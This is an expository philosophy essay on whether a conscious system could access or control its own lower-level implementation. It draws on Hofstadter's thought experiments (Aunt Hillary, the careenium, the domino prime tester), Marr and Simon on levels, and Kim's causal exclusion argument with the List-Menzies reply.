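# Whether a Conscious System Can Access and Control Its Own Implementation

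## What a lower level is and what controlling it would mean

A system's implementation consists of the lower-level parts and processes that produce its higher-level activity, as neurons produce thinking in a brain. To control its implementation, a conscious system would have to command those parts itself. People mostly cannot do this. A person can decide to memorise a telephone number but cannot decide which neurons will store it. Introspection does not even reveal that neurons exist, so anatomists had to find them with microscopes. Engineers can read and rewrite every number in a computer's memory, but they do this from outside, and it does not follow that a mind in the computer could do it from inside.

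### Levels of description

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system and explaining its behaviour. For example, we can describe the gas in a closed box as an enormous number of molecules, each with a position and a velocity, that move and collide according to the laws of mechanics. We can also describe it in terms of its pressure p, volume V and temperature T, which obey the law pV = cT, where c is a constant for a fixed quantity of gas.

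The gas law follows from the motion of the molecules. Suppose the box is a cube of side L, and a molecule of mass m flies back and forth between two opposite walls at speed u. Each bounce gives the wall a momentum of 2mu. The molecule travels a distance 2L between hits on the same wall, so it hits that wall u/2L times a second, and the average force is mu²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mu²/V, because L³ is the volume. For N molecules, pV = Nm⟨u²⟩, where the brackets mark an average. Temperature in a gas is proportional to the molecules' average energy of motion, so m⟨u²⟩ = kT, where k is a constant of nature, and therefore pV = NkT. The c of the gas law is Nk. The derivation treats the molecules as independent of one another, which is nearly true of a thin gas. Engineers can use the law to design a pressure cooker without referring to molecules.

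Which level counts as the lowest depends on the inquiry. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) observed that biologists may treat a cell, a protein molecule or an amino acid residue as elementary, depending on their research, while astronomers can treat a whole galaxy as elementary for some purposes. An elementary process is therefore the smallest step that counts at the chosen implementation level, such as one neuron firing. A mind that could control its neurons individually might still be unable to control the molecules inside them.

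The temperature of the gas cannot change unless something about the molecules changes. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. A-properties supervene on B-properties if no two things can differ in their A-properties without differing in their B-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates it with a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, since that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical detail, but it need not sell for the same price. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he suggested that nothing can change in some mental respect without changing in some physical respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nearly everyone now accepts some version of this, even those who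 think mind and matter are distinct. They disagree about how strongly a mental change without a physical one is ruled out, and in particular whether only the laws of nature rule it out.

Supervenience allows the lower level to change while the higher level stays the same, as when the molecules of a gas rearrange themselves at a constant temperature. It is also only a pattern of covariation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* recounts that philosophers worried early on that it might merely indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determining relation itself, and many now prefer to speak of "grounding". So the fact that a thought cannot change without a change in the neurons does not yet show whether the thinker can control the neurons.

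A higher-level state is multiply realizable when many lower-level states correspond to it. In *Top-down causation and emergence*, the cosmologist George Ellis writes that billions of different arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, pressure and density, and that numerous molecular configurations give a neuron the same functional state. He calls each such set of arrangements an equivalence class. Averaging over the molecules discards information, so nobody can work out a particular molecule's position from the temperature. If thoughts are related to neurons roughly as temperature is related to molecules, a mind could know its own thoughts perfectly and still be unable to work out from them what any given neuron was doing. In choosing a thought, it would choose an equivalence class, and something else would determine which member of the class occurred.

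The term is better known from a stronger claim that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in the 1960s. He argued that creatures with very different nervous systems, and perhaps machines, could share a mental state such as pain, so pain could not be identical to one kind of nerve activity. Critics have answered that neuroscientists rely on real similarities between the brains of different species, and that physics explains temperature even though it is a somewhat different physical quantity in a gas than in a solid. The point about access depends only on the weaker claim, which is hard to deny, that many low-level states within a single system can do the same higher-level job.

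Machines that process information also have levels. The neuroscientist David Marr explained them in *The Philosophy and the Approach* using a supermarket cash register. The first level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't change the bill, and that returning an item cancels its price, and rules like these determine that the right operation is addition. The second level is the procedure, which includes how numbers are represented (as decimal numerals, say) and the steps for combining them, such as starting from the right-hand digits and carrying. The third level is the hardware that carries out the steps. Different hardware can follow the same procedure, so a child doing sums on paper may follow the same steps as the register's transistors. Marr also gives the example of a computer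 built from Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, which ran a standard procedure for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

Each of these three levels leaves a wide choice open at the others, so they are coupled, in Marr's phrase, "but only loosely". The number of levels is partly a matter of convenience, since the earlier *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four. The levels differ in how they describe the system, not in size. The carrying procedure is a description of what the transistors are doing, not a large thing composed of them in the way a gas is composed of small molecules.

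Marr's account also helps define access. The number thirty-seven is written 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. It is easy to see whether a decimal numeral stands for a power of ten, but harder to see whether it stands for a power of two. In binary the reverse is true. Each notation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where, as Marr says, it may be quite hard to recover. Information can therefore be inside a machine in a form that the rest of the machine cannot use. In a bare sense, for example, all the facts about a person's neurons are already inside the person's head. A system has access to its implementation only if it can obtain information about it and use that information in thought or report.

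### How far a level is sealed off

Simon offered a general explanation of why we can predict a gas or a cash register while ignoring nearly everything about its parts. His example was the heating of a building. The outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

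A table of numbers rᵢⱼ gives the rate at which heat flows from each cubicle i to each cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. The number is zero if the cubicles share no wall, large if only a partition separates them, and small if a room wall does. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the table's diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small quantity ε. Simon called a system of this kind nearly decomposable. Each room settles down almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate, through their average temperatures. After the first few hours, one temperature reading per room is therefore enough to describe the behaviour of the entire building.

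*The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) argues that behaviour at each level depends only on a simplified, approximate characterisation of the level beneath. This is why chemists could learn a great deal about matter before anyone had a theory of atoms. Otherwise, the safety of bridges might depend on the correct theory of elementary particles. Simon treats computers as an extreme case, because almost nothing in a working computer's behaviour depends on what its hardware is made from, except that its speed rules out certain slow components.

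Simon asked what a scientist needs to know about a system from outside, but his argument also seems to apply to what one part of a system can learn about another. If the other rooms in a building respond only to a room's average temperature, an instrument elsewhere in the building can register that average but not the differences between the room's cubicles. Likewise, a mind whose reports depended only on aggregate properties of its neurons could register those properties but not the differences between individual neurons, however intelligent it was.

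By Simon's own account, nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems. He thought they were common in nature because complex things evolve faster when they can be assembled from stable subassemblies, but he allowed that complex systems without this structure might exist and largely escape human understanding. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, judges his view significantly incomplete in light of later work on complex adaptive systems. Brains are an especially awkward case. Simon remarked that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances. Distant parts of a brain may therefore be less isolated from one another than near decomposability requires.

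Strain can also expose a lower level. Simon noted that a bridge in ordinary use is simply a flat surface to drive on, and that we learn about its materials only when traffic overloads it. Something similar happens in perception. Marr listed the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb among the effects that belong mainly to the physical mechanisms of vision. Someone who sees an afterimage is experiencing an effect of her own hardware, but nothing in the experience identifies it as one, so it gives her very little access to that hardware until she has read some physiology.

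### Senses of control

A system controls its lower level, in the sense that matters here, if it can choose a low-level state and bring that state about because it has chosen it. Thinkers also control their neurons in a trivial sense, because if a thought is neural activity, thinking something new puts neurons in a new state. But by that standard, a gas controls its molecules whenever it warms up. The philosopher Kearns, in *Control*, defines control as a matter of degree. An agent controls a state of affairs to the extent that the agent's wants or intentions cause it, "non-deviantly", and make it probable. The word "non-deviantly" excludes flukes. If a man wants his pulse to rise, and it rises because he is so anxious about failing, he gets what he wanted without controlling it.

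A system can have access to a lower level without controlling it, or control it with little access. A person can feel her heart pounding without being able to stop it by deciding to, so she has some access but no direct control. When she raises her arm, many muscle fibres contract as she intended, but she doesn't know which ones, so she has more control than access.

The arm is also an example of control by content, in which a system changes its lower-level states by thinking of, imagining or intending something, without selecting the parts that change. Control by element would mean selecting a particular neuron, or a particular number in memory, and setting its state. The gas is a physical parallel to control by content. Ellis points out that pushing in a piston makes the molecules move faster, although the person pushing has not selected any of them. He counts this as top-down causation,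 the influence of a higher-level condition on lower-level parts. A sceptic will reply that the piston is also made of molecules, and that these molecules cause the whole effect. Ellis's example of a thermostat is closer to control proper, because the device measures the gap between the actual temperature and the set temperature and acts to close it. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees for years without being able to direct the movement of any individual air molecule.

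It also matters whether a system reaches its implementation from within or by an external route. A woman who drinks coffee to stay awake alters her own brain chemistry deliberately and fairly reliably, but she does it by an external route. Drugs, surgery and code editors all act on the implementation from outside, and they would work much the same if another person applied them. Access can be external too. A patient watching her own brain scan learns something true about her neurons, and so does the technician beside her. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" only for knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer with the same visible evidence could not have. A mind with excellent tools but no privileged access would know and control its implementation only as an outside engineer could.

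Changing the states of the parts also differs from changing the laws they follow. The piston changes the speeds of the molecules but not the laws of motion. In a computer, whether something counts as a state or a law can depend on the level of description because, as Simon observed, the programs that govern the system can be stored in its own memory. A program's code works as a law while the program runs, but at the level of the memory chips it is a pattern of stored charge that a suitable operation can overwrite. A program that rewrote itself would change its rules at one level by changing states at a lower one, without changing the physics of the transistors.

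"Conscious" here means that a system has experiences of some kind, so there is something it is like to be that system. Nobody knows whether several of the systems researchers have tested are conscious, but researchers can study a system's access to its own workings without knowing this.

Control also varies in how fine it is. Kearns distinguishes fineness from effectiveness, which is how reliably the agent gets the result, and from extent, which is the number of things the agent controls. A tightrope walker has effective, fine and extensive control of her own body. A person trying to calm down may have extensive control, since the effort alters a great deal in the brain and the glands, but that control is very coarse. For any system that might have a mind, we can therefore ask what it can read of its own implementation, what it can change, whether it does so from within or through tools,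 and whether it can reach single elements or only act in bulk.

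## Hofstadter's thinking program that cannot add fast

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the classic argument that a mind cannot access the processes it runs on. In Chapter X of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (Hofstadter, 1979), he treats the mind as software and the brain as hardware. He writes that people cannot make their neurons fire faster or slower, rewire their brains or redesign the inside of a neuron, but they can control how they think. For example, someone can learn to approach a problem through a new set of concepts, which Hofstadter describes as reprogramming the mind. This control is limited, since nobody can become cleverer by an act of will or learn a language as fast as they would like. Hofstadter attributes these limits to the brain's organisation and thinks people are so used to them that they rarely notice them.

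Chapter XIX extends the point to machines. It includes ten questions about the future of artificial intelligence, with answers that Hofstadter calls speculations. One question is whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast. Hofstadter's answer is "perhaps not", even though an ordinary computer of the late 1970s could do hundreds of thousands of additions a second. He argues that a person's neurons also carry out elaborate calculations, but she can't load the prices on a grocery bill into them and read off the total. He puts this as a parody of Descartes: "I think; therefore I have no access to the level where I sum." The word *sum* in *cogito ergo sum* means "I am", so the level that does the adding is also the level that keeps the thinker in existence.

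Hofstadter also expects a thinking program to add slowly because of how it would represent numbers. A chip stores the number two as the binary digits 10, but a thinker has a concept of two with many associations, including the words "couple" and "deuce", the dots on a domino, the shape of the numeral and the idea of evenness. A program that thought about numbers in this way would have much more to handle at each step, so it might add about as slowly as people do. This is separate from the question of access, because a mind with such a concept could still pass its sums down to the circuits if it had some way to reach them.

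Hofstadter gives three reasons why the program could not or should not reach its own circuits, and any one of them could be true while the others were false. The first is that the thinking level has no channel to the circuits. The second is that such a channel would do harm, because the mind would disrupt what it runs on. The third, which he argues in Chapter XX, is that even a system that modifies itself rests on rules that it does not modify.

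### No channel to the circuits

Hofstadter uses the word "symbol" for a pattern of neural activity that stands for something, such as the number two or a person's grandmother. On his account, thinking consists of symbols activating other symbols, and the self exists at this level. We can reconstruct the no-channel argument from this account. A symbol becomes active only when many neurons fire in the right pattern, and no single neuron has much effect on whether this happens. So no symbol stands for the state of a particular neuron, and a thinker who thinks only in symbols cannot think about that neuron's state or send it an instruction.

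The dialogue *Ant Fugue*, which follows Chapter X, turns this into a story. An anteater describes his friendship with Aunt Hillary, an ant colony that can hold a conversation. The individual ants are stupid, but they form teams, the teams form larger teams, and the highest-level teams are the symbols in which Aunt Hillary thinks. To talk to her, the anteater draws trails in the moist ground with a stick. The ants follow his trails and gradually make new ones, which he reads as her reply. When he arrives, the ants smell him and panic, but Aunt Hillary is pleased, because she recognizes her friend by the change in their distribution. She never converses with her ants. The same ants had earlier belonged to a colony with a quite different mind, until a flood scattered them and the survivors regrouped as Aunt Hillary.

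The story makes it easier to imagine a mind that knows nothing of its own parts, but it doesn't show that every mind must be like this. Aunt Hillary cannot tell what a given ant is doing because none of her symbols depends on a single ant. If Hofstadter had included a team of ants that always arranged itself according to where one particular ant was, Aunt Hillary would have had access to that ant, though to no others. Whether a mind has such access depends on how its parts are arranged.

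Each location in a computer's memory has a numerical address, and a program can use that address to read what is stored there. A designer could therefore let a thinking program read any number in the memory that holds its own processes, and could supply the result in whatever form the program reasons with. People have no such facility for inspecting individual neurons, but that is weak evidence about a machine whose designer chose to include one.

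Hofstadter describes a more general difficulty in Chapter XX of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he imagines a robot that has a symbol for itself and must choose between two options, L and R. The choice emerges from the interaction of all its symbols, including the one for itself. Unlike an ordinary chess program, the robot monitors its own workings and has ideas about its ideas. But it cannot monitor all of its workings, so it cannot tell where its decision came from. Hofstadter suggests that the feeling of free will arises from this mixture of self-knowledge and self-ignorance.

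The robot's monitoring must be incomplete. Suppose that its memory holds N binary digits, and that a full description of its present state also takes N digits. Storing that description would fill the memory and leave no room for the processes that were supposed to use it. The robot could store a shorter description if its state happened to be very regular, but the states of a working mind probably aren't. This limit rules out a complete, up-to-date picture of everything at once, but it does not stop the robot from reading any single location, or all of them in turn while they keep changing.

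Hofstadter is best known for his use of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. He doesn't rely on the theorem here. In Chapter XX, he sees no Gödelian obstacle to understanding in general how brains work, much as we understand how car engines work. He thinks understanding a single brain in every detail, especially one's own, would be a very different task.

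In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter (2007) contrasts the brain, which has many levels between neurons and thoughts, with a gas, which has no natural level between its molecules and the whole. A mind with no channel to its neurons might therefore still be able to observe or direct some of the larger structures they form. The no-channel argument doesn't establish how far down a mind's access could extend.

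### Whether a channel would do harm

Hofstadter thinks people are lucky that they cannot reach the neurons that do their thinking, because they would get "addle-brained" if they could. He says an intelligent program must not gain access to its own circuits either, or it would get "addle-CPU'd" (the CPU is the processor that carries out a computer's instructions). This warning would be unnecessary if such access were impossible, and Hofstadter has already more or less granted that a designer could provide it.

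To see the danger Hofstadter has in mind, suppose a woman in a supermarket could load the prices of her groceries into some of her neurons. Those neurons were presumably already doing something, such as helping her remember where she had parked, and the prices would displace it. She would also be using other neurons to choose them. If she loaded a price into one of those by mistake, she might damage the ability that would have let her notice the mistake.

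However, the woman's access is unusually clumsy. She writes without looking, she writes into neurons that are in use, and she can't undo the result. Software engineers can avoid all three problems. A program can read a digital memory without changing its contents. It can do its sums in a spare region of memory, and since the 1960s operating systems have used memory protection to stop programs from writing outside the regions allotted to them. It can also copy itself, alter the copy, test it and delete it if it works badly, as some AI systems that edit code now do. These precautions can fail, particularly if the program has to judge its own changes. Even so, the argument gives a designer reason to restrict and test a mind's access to its circuits, but not to rule out access entirely.

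A mind with tools for safely changing itself would still have to know what changes to make. In Chapter X, Hofstadter recalls talking to two programmers who looked after a shared computer. It ran well with up to about 35 users and then became very slow. He joked that they should find where the system stored the number 35 and change it to 60. The number wasn't stored anywhere, because the limit resulted from how the whole system was organised. Likewise, he says, a sprinter who runs 100 yards in 9.3 seconds doesn't have the number 9.3 stored in his body. The same could be true of a mind's patience or intelligence, and in Chapter XIX Hofstadter doubts that anyone could tune an intelligent program by adjusting a few locations in its memory.

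So a mind could have perfectly precise control over its individual elements and still find that control of little use. A program that wanted to become more patient might be able to set any number in its memory without knowing which ones to set. It would have to do research to develop a theory of how its elements produce its patience.

### A mind with a calculator

Hofstadter concedes that a designer could give the thinking program a pocket calculator, or build one in. The program would then answer sums quickly, but he says it would perform like a person holding a calculator. Combining a reliable, mindless part with an intelligent, fallible one would not necessarily make the machine reliable, because the intelligent part might enter the wrong figures or add when it should subtract. He concludes that anyone who only wants correct sums should use the calculator by itself.

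This gives up the prediction that a thinking computer would add slowly, at least for any machine whose designer included a calculator. It keeps the claim about access, because the calculator is not one of the circuits that do the program's thinking, and the program could use it without learning anything about those circuits.

The comparison with a hand-held calculator is less convincing. Most adults recall that six sevens are forty-two without working it out, through a process they can't inspect. If a built-in calculator delivered its answers in the same way, the program might regard quick addition as one of its own abilities, like memory, and it's not obvious that it would be wrong. The program would have no insight into how the ability worked, but people also lack that insight into most of their own abilities.

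The calculator also counts against the warning about addled circuits. It may be made of the same kind of transistors as the rest of the machine and sit on the same chip. The program can put numbers into it and take an answer out without harming its own thinking, because that thinking doesn't depend on what those transistors are doing. A mind can therefore safely control part of its machine's hardware, provided the designer has set that part aside.

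### The inviolate level

In Chapter XX, Hofstadter turns to systems that do change their own rules. He imagines a form of chess in which the arrangement of the pieces also encodes the rules of play, so each move must obey the current rules and also changes them. He calls this a tangled hierarchy, because the moves and the rules govern each other and neither is clearly the higher level. Yet no move can alter the players' agreement to take turns or their conventions for reading a position as a set of rules. Hofstadter calls this the inviolate level. The players could decide to let moves change the reading conventions too, but they would need further conventions for how to do so, and those would form a new inviolate level.

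Hofstadter's example from computing is LISP, a programming language in which programs and data are both lists. A LISP program can therefore edit another program, or itself, as easily as it edits a table of figures. For example, a program might contain the list (PLUS X 1). The interpreter, a second program that runs the first, reads PLUS, looks up the value of X, say 5, and adds 1 to get 6. If another line of the LISP program then replaces the 1 with a 2, the interpreter finds (PLUS X 2) the next time it reaches the list, and the result is 7.

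Considered alone, the LISP program has changed its own instructions. But the interpreter treats that program as data, and at its level the only change is that a 1 in the data became a 2. The interpreter itself, including its rule for a list that begins with PLUS, stayed the same. Hofstadter accepts both descriptions and compares them with two ways of looking at *Drawing Hands*, M. C. Escher's lithograph of two hands that appear to draw each other. Within the picture each hand creates the other, but Escher drew them both, and neither hand can affect him.

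Hofstadter thinks the mind is in the same position. People change their mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules, but their neurons keep working in the same simple way. He suggests that people feel they program themselves because they see the tangle of symbols and not the neurons underneath it. He doesn't regard the fixed level as a defect. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a pioneering checkers program, had argued that a computer can't want anything because somebody else programmed it, and that it could have its own desires only if it programmed itself from nothing. Hofstadter replies that people don't program themselves from nothing either. The lowest-level rules are part of the hardware, which runs by the laws of physics and needs no further rule to start it. People still have desires, and he sees no reason why machines couldn't.

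The argument for an inviolate level seems sound but limited. When a system changes a rule, some process must carry out the change, and that process must work in some way, so there is always some rule that the system isn't changing at that moment. It doesn't follow that any one rule stays fixed permanently, just as a hospital can always have a doctor on duty without any one doctor working all the time. An interpreter is itself a program in the computer's memory, so a LISP program with the right instructions could, if nothing prevents it, write a new interpreter and start it in place of the old one. Programmers do something similar when they use a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, to build its replacement.

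In 1982 the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-LISP, a dialect of LISP in which a program can pause, inspect the state of the interpreter running it, change that state and carry on. In principle, that interpreter runs on another interpreter, which the program can also inspect, and so on without end. A real computer has to simulate this endless series of interpreters with a single fixed program, so Hofstadter's claim still holds. But a 3-LISP program can inspect and change the layer that Hofstadter treats as out of reach in his LISP example.

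The laws of physics, at least, are fixed for every machine and brain, so they don't help us compare minds. A program that could rewrite its memories, goals and methods of reasoning would have far more control over its implementation than any human has, even though it couldn't alter the behaviour of an electron. The argument shows that a mind must leave something unchanged, but not that this includes anything the mind would want to change.

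Even in people, less is fixed than the wording of Chapter X suggests. A violinist who practises for years changes the strengths of many connections between her neurons, so in one sense she does rewire her brain. She does this through control by content, by thinking about the music. In Chapter XX, Hofstadter makes the narrower claim that nobody can make their neurons run in a non-neural way by thinking. This claim is about the laws that neurons follow, and it is compatible with a good deal of control over their states.

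### Simms and simmballs

If neurons follow their own rules whatever a person thinks, we might wonder whether the thinking does anything. Hofstadter (1982) took up this question in the essay *Who shoves whom around inside the careenium?* The neuroscientist Roger Sperry had asked in 1965 who pushes whom around among the causal forces in the brain. Hofstadter's "careenium", a pun on "cranium", is a thought experiment that he retold in *I Am a Strange Loop*.

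The careenium is a frictionless table on which huge numbers of tiny magnetic marbles, called simms, rush about and collide. Simms that meet at low speed can stick together, and over time they form large clusters called simmballs, which may each contain a million simms and hardly move. The walls of the table flex slightly when something outside touches them or a breeze blows. This changes how the simms bounce, which slowly shifts the nearest simmballs. One simmball might always respond to breezes and another to sharp blows. The positions of the simmballs thus come to record events outside the table, and an observer who knew the code could read those events from the simmballs but not from any single simm.

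Seen close up and at normal speed, the simms do all the pushing. They bounce off the simmballs as a pinball bounces off pins, and slowly move them around. Hofstadter then imagines a speeded-up film taken from further away. The simms blur into a grey background, and the simmballs seem to move by themselves and push each other around. Their interactions follow a logic based on what they stand for, so we might see one idea remind the system of another. Hofstadter says that which view is true depends on the level one chooses to look at. He insists that this answer is consistent with the laws of physics, and he posits no extra force acting on the simms.

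We can use the careenium to work out what a mind like this could know about its own parts. If a simm hits a stationary simmball head-on and bounces straight back, and the simmball has a million times its mass, conservation of momentum and energy implies that the simmball moves off at about two millionths of the simm's speed. Thousands of other simms also hit the simmball from all sides. If 10,000 such blows come from random directions, most of their effect cancels. The remainder is typically about as strong as 100 blows in one direction, because it grows with the square root of the number of blows. A simmball's motion therefore reflects many collisions together, and we can infer almost nothing from it about any one of them.

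But the blows don't cancel completely, so the simmballs jiggle a little. Hofstadter compares this to Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny particles in water, which Einstein explained in 1905 as the effect of collisions with molecules. Molecules were still hypothetical then, and Einstein's explanation helped establish that they exist. A sufficiently clever careenium might similarly notice a jitter in its thoughts that their logic didn't explain, and infer that it consisted of very many small, fast parts. It would then know what kind of implementation it had, but it still couldn't locate any individual simm.

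It is harder to say whether the careenium could control its simms. Hofstadter prefers the distant view because it lets us understand the events on the table, which we couldn't do by following every simm. A reductionist can agree and still say that the simmballs are only a convenient shorthand for what the simms do. Our need for the shorthand comes from our own limits, and may not be evidence that the simmballs push anything.

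Hofstadter had anticipated part of this reply in Chapter XX of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he allows for more than one kind of causation between levels. One event may physically cause another, or we may say that it causes the other only because it is a translation of that event into the vocabulary of a different level. If a thought in the careenium causes its simms to move only in this second sense, it moves them in the same trivial way that a warming gas moves its molecules.

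## A domino chain that tests for primes

A mind can control its neurons only if something at the level of thoughts can affect them. If only the small parts cause anything, as in the close-up view of the careenium, a woman who decides to relax does not change her brain by deciding. In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter explores this with a simpler machine, a computer built from dominoes. Each domino has a spring that stands it up again soon after it falls, so a row can carry one signal after another, and rows can fork, join and form loops. Hofstadter imagines such a network testing whether a number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself.

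To enter the number 641, an operator places 641 dominoes end to end in a stretch reserved for the input and tips over the first domino in the network. One loop tests whether 2 divides the number, another tests 3, and so on. If a loop finds a divisor, it sends a signal down a separate row, the "divisor stretch". The divisor stretch never falls for 641, because 641 is prime. None of the nine primes from 2 to 23 divides it, and any composite number below 841 (29 times 29) has a prime factor smaller than 29.

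An observer who doesn't know what the machine is for points to a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. Hofstadter accepts the answer that its neighbour never falls as correct, but says it only moves the question to another domino. He prefers the answer that 641 is prime, which refers to nothing physical. Later in the book he goes further and says that the primality of 641 is what "most truly topples" certain dominoes, and that people's wants cause their actions at least as much.

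The two answers refer to different points in the same chain of events. The answer about primality refers to the start, which is the number of dominoes in the input stretch, while the neighbour's failure to fall comes late in the chain. The answer about primality also covers more cases. If the input had contained 643 or 647 dominoes, which are also prime numbers, a different sequence of dominoes would have fallen but this domino would still be standing. With 642, the test for divisibility by 2 would have knocked it over.

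However, "641 is prime" could be a claim about the number 641 or about the row of dominoes in the input stretch. The number could not have failed to be prime, so it makes little sense to ask what the machine would have done in that case. But an operator can change whether the input stretch contains a prime number of dominoes. Many different physical rows share this property, so it is higher-level in the sense that matters here, and it clearly affects the divisor stretch. Hofstadter's example is more convincing if the cause is this property of the row rather than the timeless fact about the number.

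In this example, a higher-level property of the input stretch affects a single standing domino in a different part of the machine. The example does not show the whole network acting on a domino inside it, which is what many people mean by downward causation.

### Campbell's termites and Sperry's wheel

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term "downward causation" in 1974, and one of his examples was the jaw of a worker termite. The proteins in the jaw obey the laws of chemistry, but chemistry alone doesn't explain why the jaw contains these proteins and not others. The jaw's hinges and muscle attachments are well placed according to the laws of levers, and termites with such jaws left more descendants. Natural selection acted on whole insects, which helped determine which molecules later insects contained. This kind of downward causation takes many generations, and no jaw rearranges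 its own molecules.

Sperry, who had asked who pushes whom around in the brain, used the example of a wheel. Psychiatry at the Margins' blog essay *Mental Causation* takes the example from a book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Molecules that form a wheel can move in ways they couldn't separately, because the wheel can roll. Sperry thought that the organisation of brain processes similarly changes what neurons can do. Deacon accepts this but thinks "causation" is a slightly misleading word for it, because the wheel's shape changes the probabilities of its molecules' movements without the wheel colliding or reacting with them. He compares this to Aristotle's formal cause, the form or arrangement that makes a thing what it is.

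Physics accounts for every force in both examples. A physicist who knew the bonds between the wheel's molecules and the forces from the ground could work out the path of each molecule without using the word "wheel". So a sceptic can ask what the higher level contributes.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The problem of mental causation was originally how an immaterial soul could move a body. Most philosophers no longer believe in immaterial souls, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains, they now ask how mental properties could be relevant to what a body does. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued, most fully in books of 1998 and 2005, that on a popular view they could not be. Suppose a woman decides to relax. Call her decision M, the state of her neurons at that moment P, and the calmer state of her neurons a minute later P\*. The argument has four premises:

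1. **Supervenience.** M cannot change without some change in the woman's neurons, and P is enough to ensure that M occurs.
2. **Distinctness.** M is not the same thing as P, because other neural states could have realized the same decision.
3. **Causal closure of the physical.** Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So P\* has one, which is presumably P.
4. **No systematic overdetermination.** Events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two assassins' bullets strike at once.

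Now suppose that M causes P\*. By premise 3, P is already sufficient for P\*, and by premise 2, M is distinct from P, so P\* has two causes. The same would be true of every action, which premise 4 rules out. Since premise 3 keeps P as a cause, M, the decision, cannot be a cause of P\*.

In Kim's view, the argument also applies when a thought causes another thought. If the decision leads to a feeling of calm, that feeling depends on P\*, so the decision could cause the feeling only by causing P\*. He concludes that all mental causation involves downward causation.

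The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them. Someone who rejects premise 3 has to hold that physical causes are sometimes insufficient and thoughts supply the rest, and nobody has found this happening in neurons. Kim gave up premise 2 for beliefs and intentions, which he thought probably reduce to physical states and so keep their causal powers, but he held that the way experiences feel does not reduce. If he was right, the woman's decision can change her neurons, but what it feels like to make the decision may not contribute.

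Kim's argument would seem to take away the causal powers of neurons as well as those of minds, because neurons supervene on molecules. A defender of Kim can reply that a neuron is just its molecules, suitably organised, and so has whatever powers they have together. But then one can ask why a decision couldn't be just its neurons, suitably organised.

### Intentions as difference-makers

Whether the prime number of dominoes in the input causes the domino to stay up depends on what a cause is. On the philosopher James Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* (2003), X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention affects Y only through X. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the needle's position doesn't cause the weather. By this standard, the prime number does cause the domino to stay up, since adding one more domino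 to the input would make it fall.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), use a similar idea against Kim. They hold that F makes a difference to G if, among relevantly similar situations, G occurs in all those with F and in none without it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson target. Crimson is sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so the target's redness made the difference rather than its particular shade.

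Their main example comes from work by the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded from neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing have the same average rate, so the same intention can be realized by many different patterns of neural firing.

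For a small version, suppose that a monkey's intention to reach left has only three possible realizers, N1, N2 and N3, and that this time N2 occurs. Suppose also that a neuron elsewhere in the monkey's brain, Z, fires a moment later if and only if N2 has occurred.

| Neural state | Intention to reach left | Reach to the left | Neuron Z fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | yes | yes | no |
| N2 (actual) | yes | yes | yes |
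| N3 | yes | yes | no |
| Any other | no | no | no |

The intention meets both conditions for causing the reach, because the monkey reaches left whenever it has the intention and never without it. N2 meets only the first, because without N2 the monkey would probably have been in N1 or N3 and would still have reached left. So the intention caused the reach, and N2, its exact realizer, did not, although N2 was sufficient for it. List and Menzies call this "downwards exclusion" because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

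For neuron Z, the result is the reverse. The monkey can intend to reach left without Z firing, so the intention fails the first condition, while N2 meets both. Here the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one. There can also be causes at both levels. If N1 and N3 could occur only in far-fetched circumstances, and would not lead to a reach if they did, then the intention and N2 would each make a difference to the reach. List and Menzies conclude that whether causes at one level exclude causes at another varies from system to system, so we have to investigate each one.

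List and Menzies's verdict on the reach depends on which alternatives count as relevantly similar. If the most likely alternative to N2 were no intention at all, N2 would pass the test too. They reply that scientists in fields such as psychology normally expect their causal claims to hold despite small changes in the physical details. That is reasonable, but it is partly a convention about which comparisons to make. A sceptic might add that the average firing rate is a neural property and passes the test just as well as the intention does. That may well be true, but the obvious explanation would then be that having the intention consists in having that firing rate, so the intention has all of the firing rate's effects.

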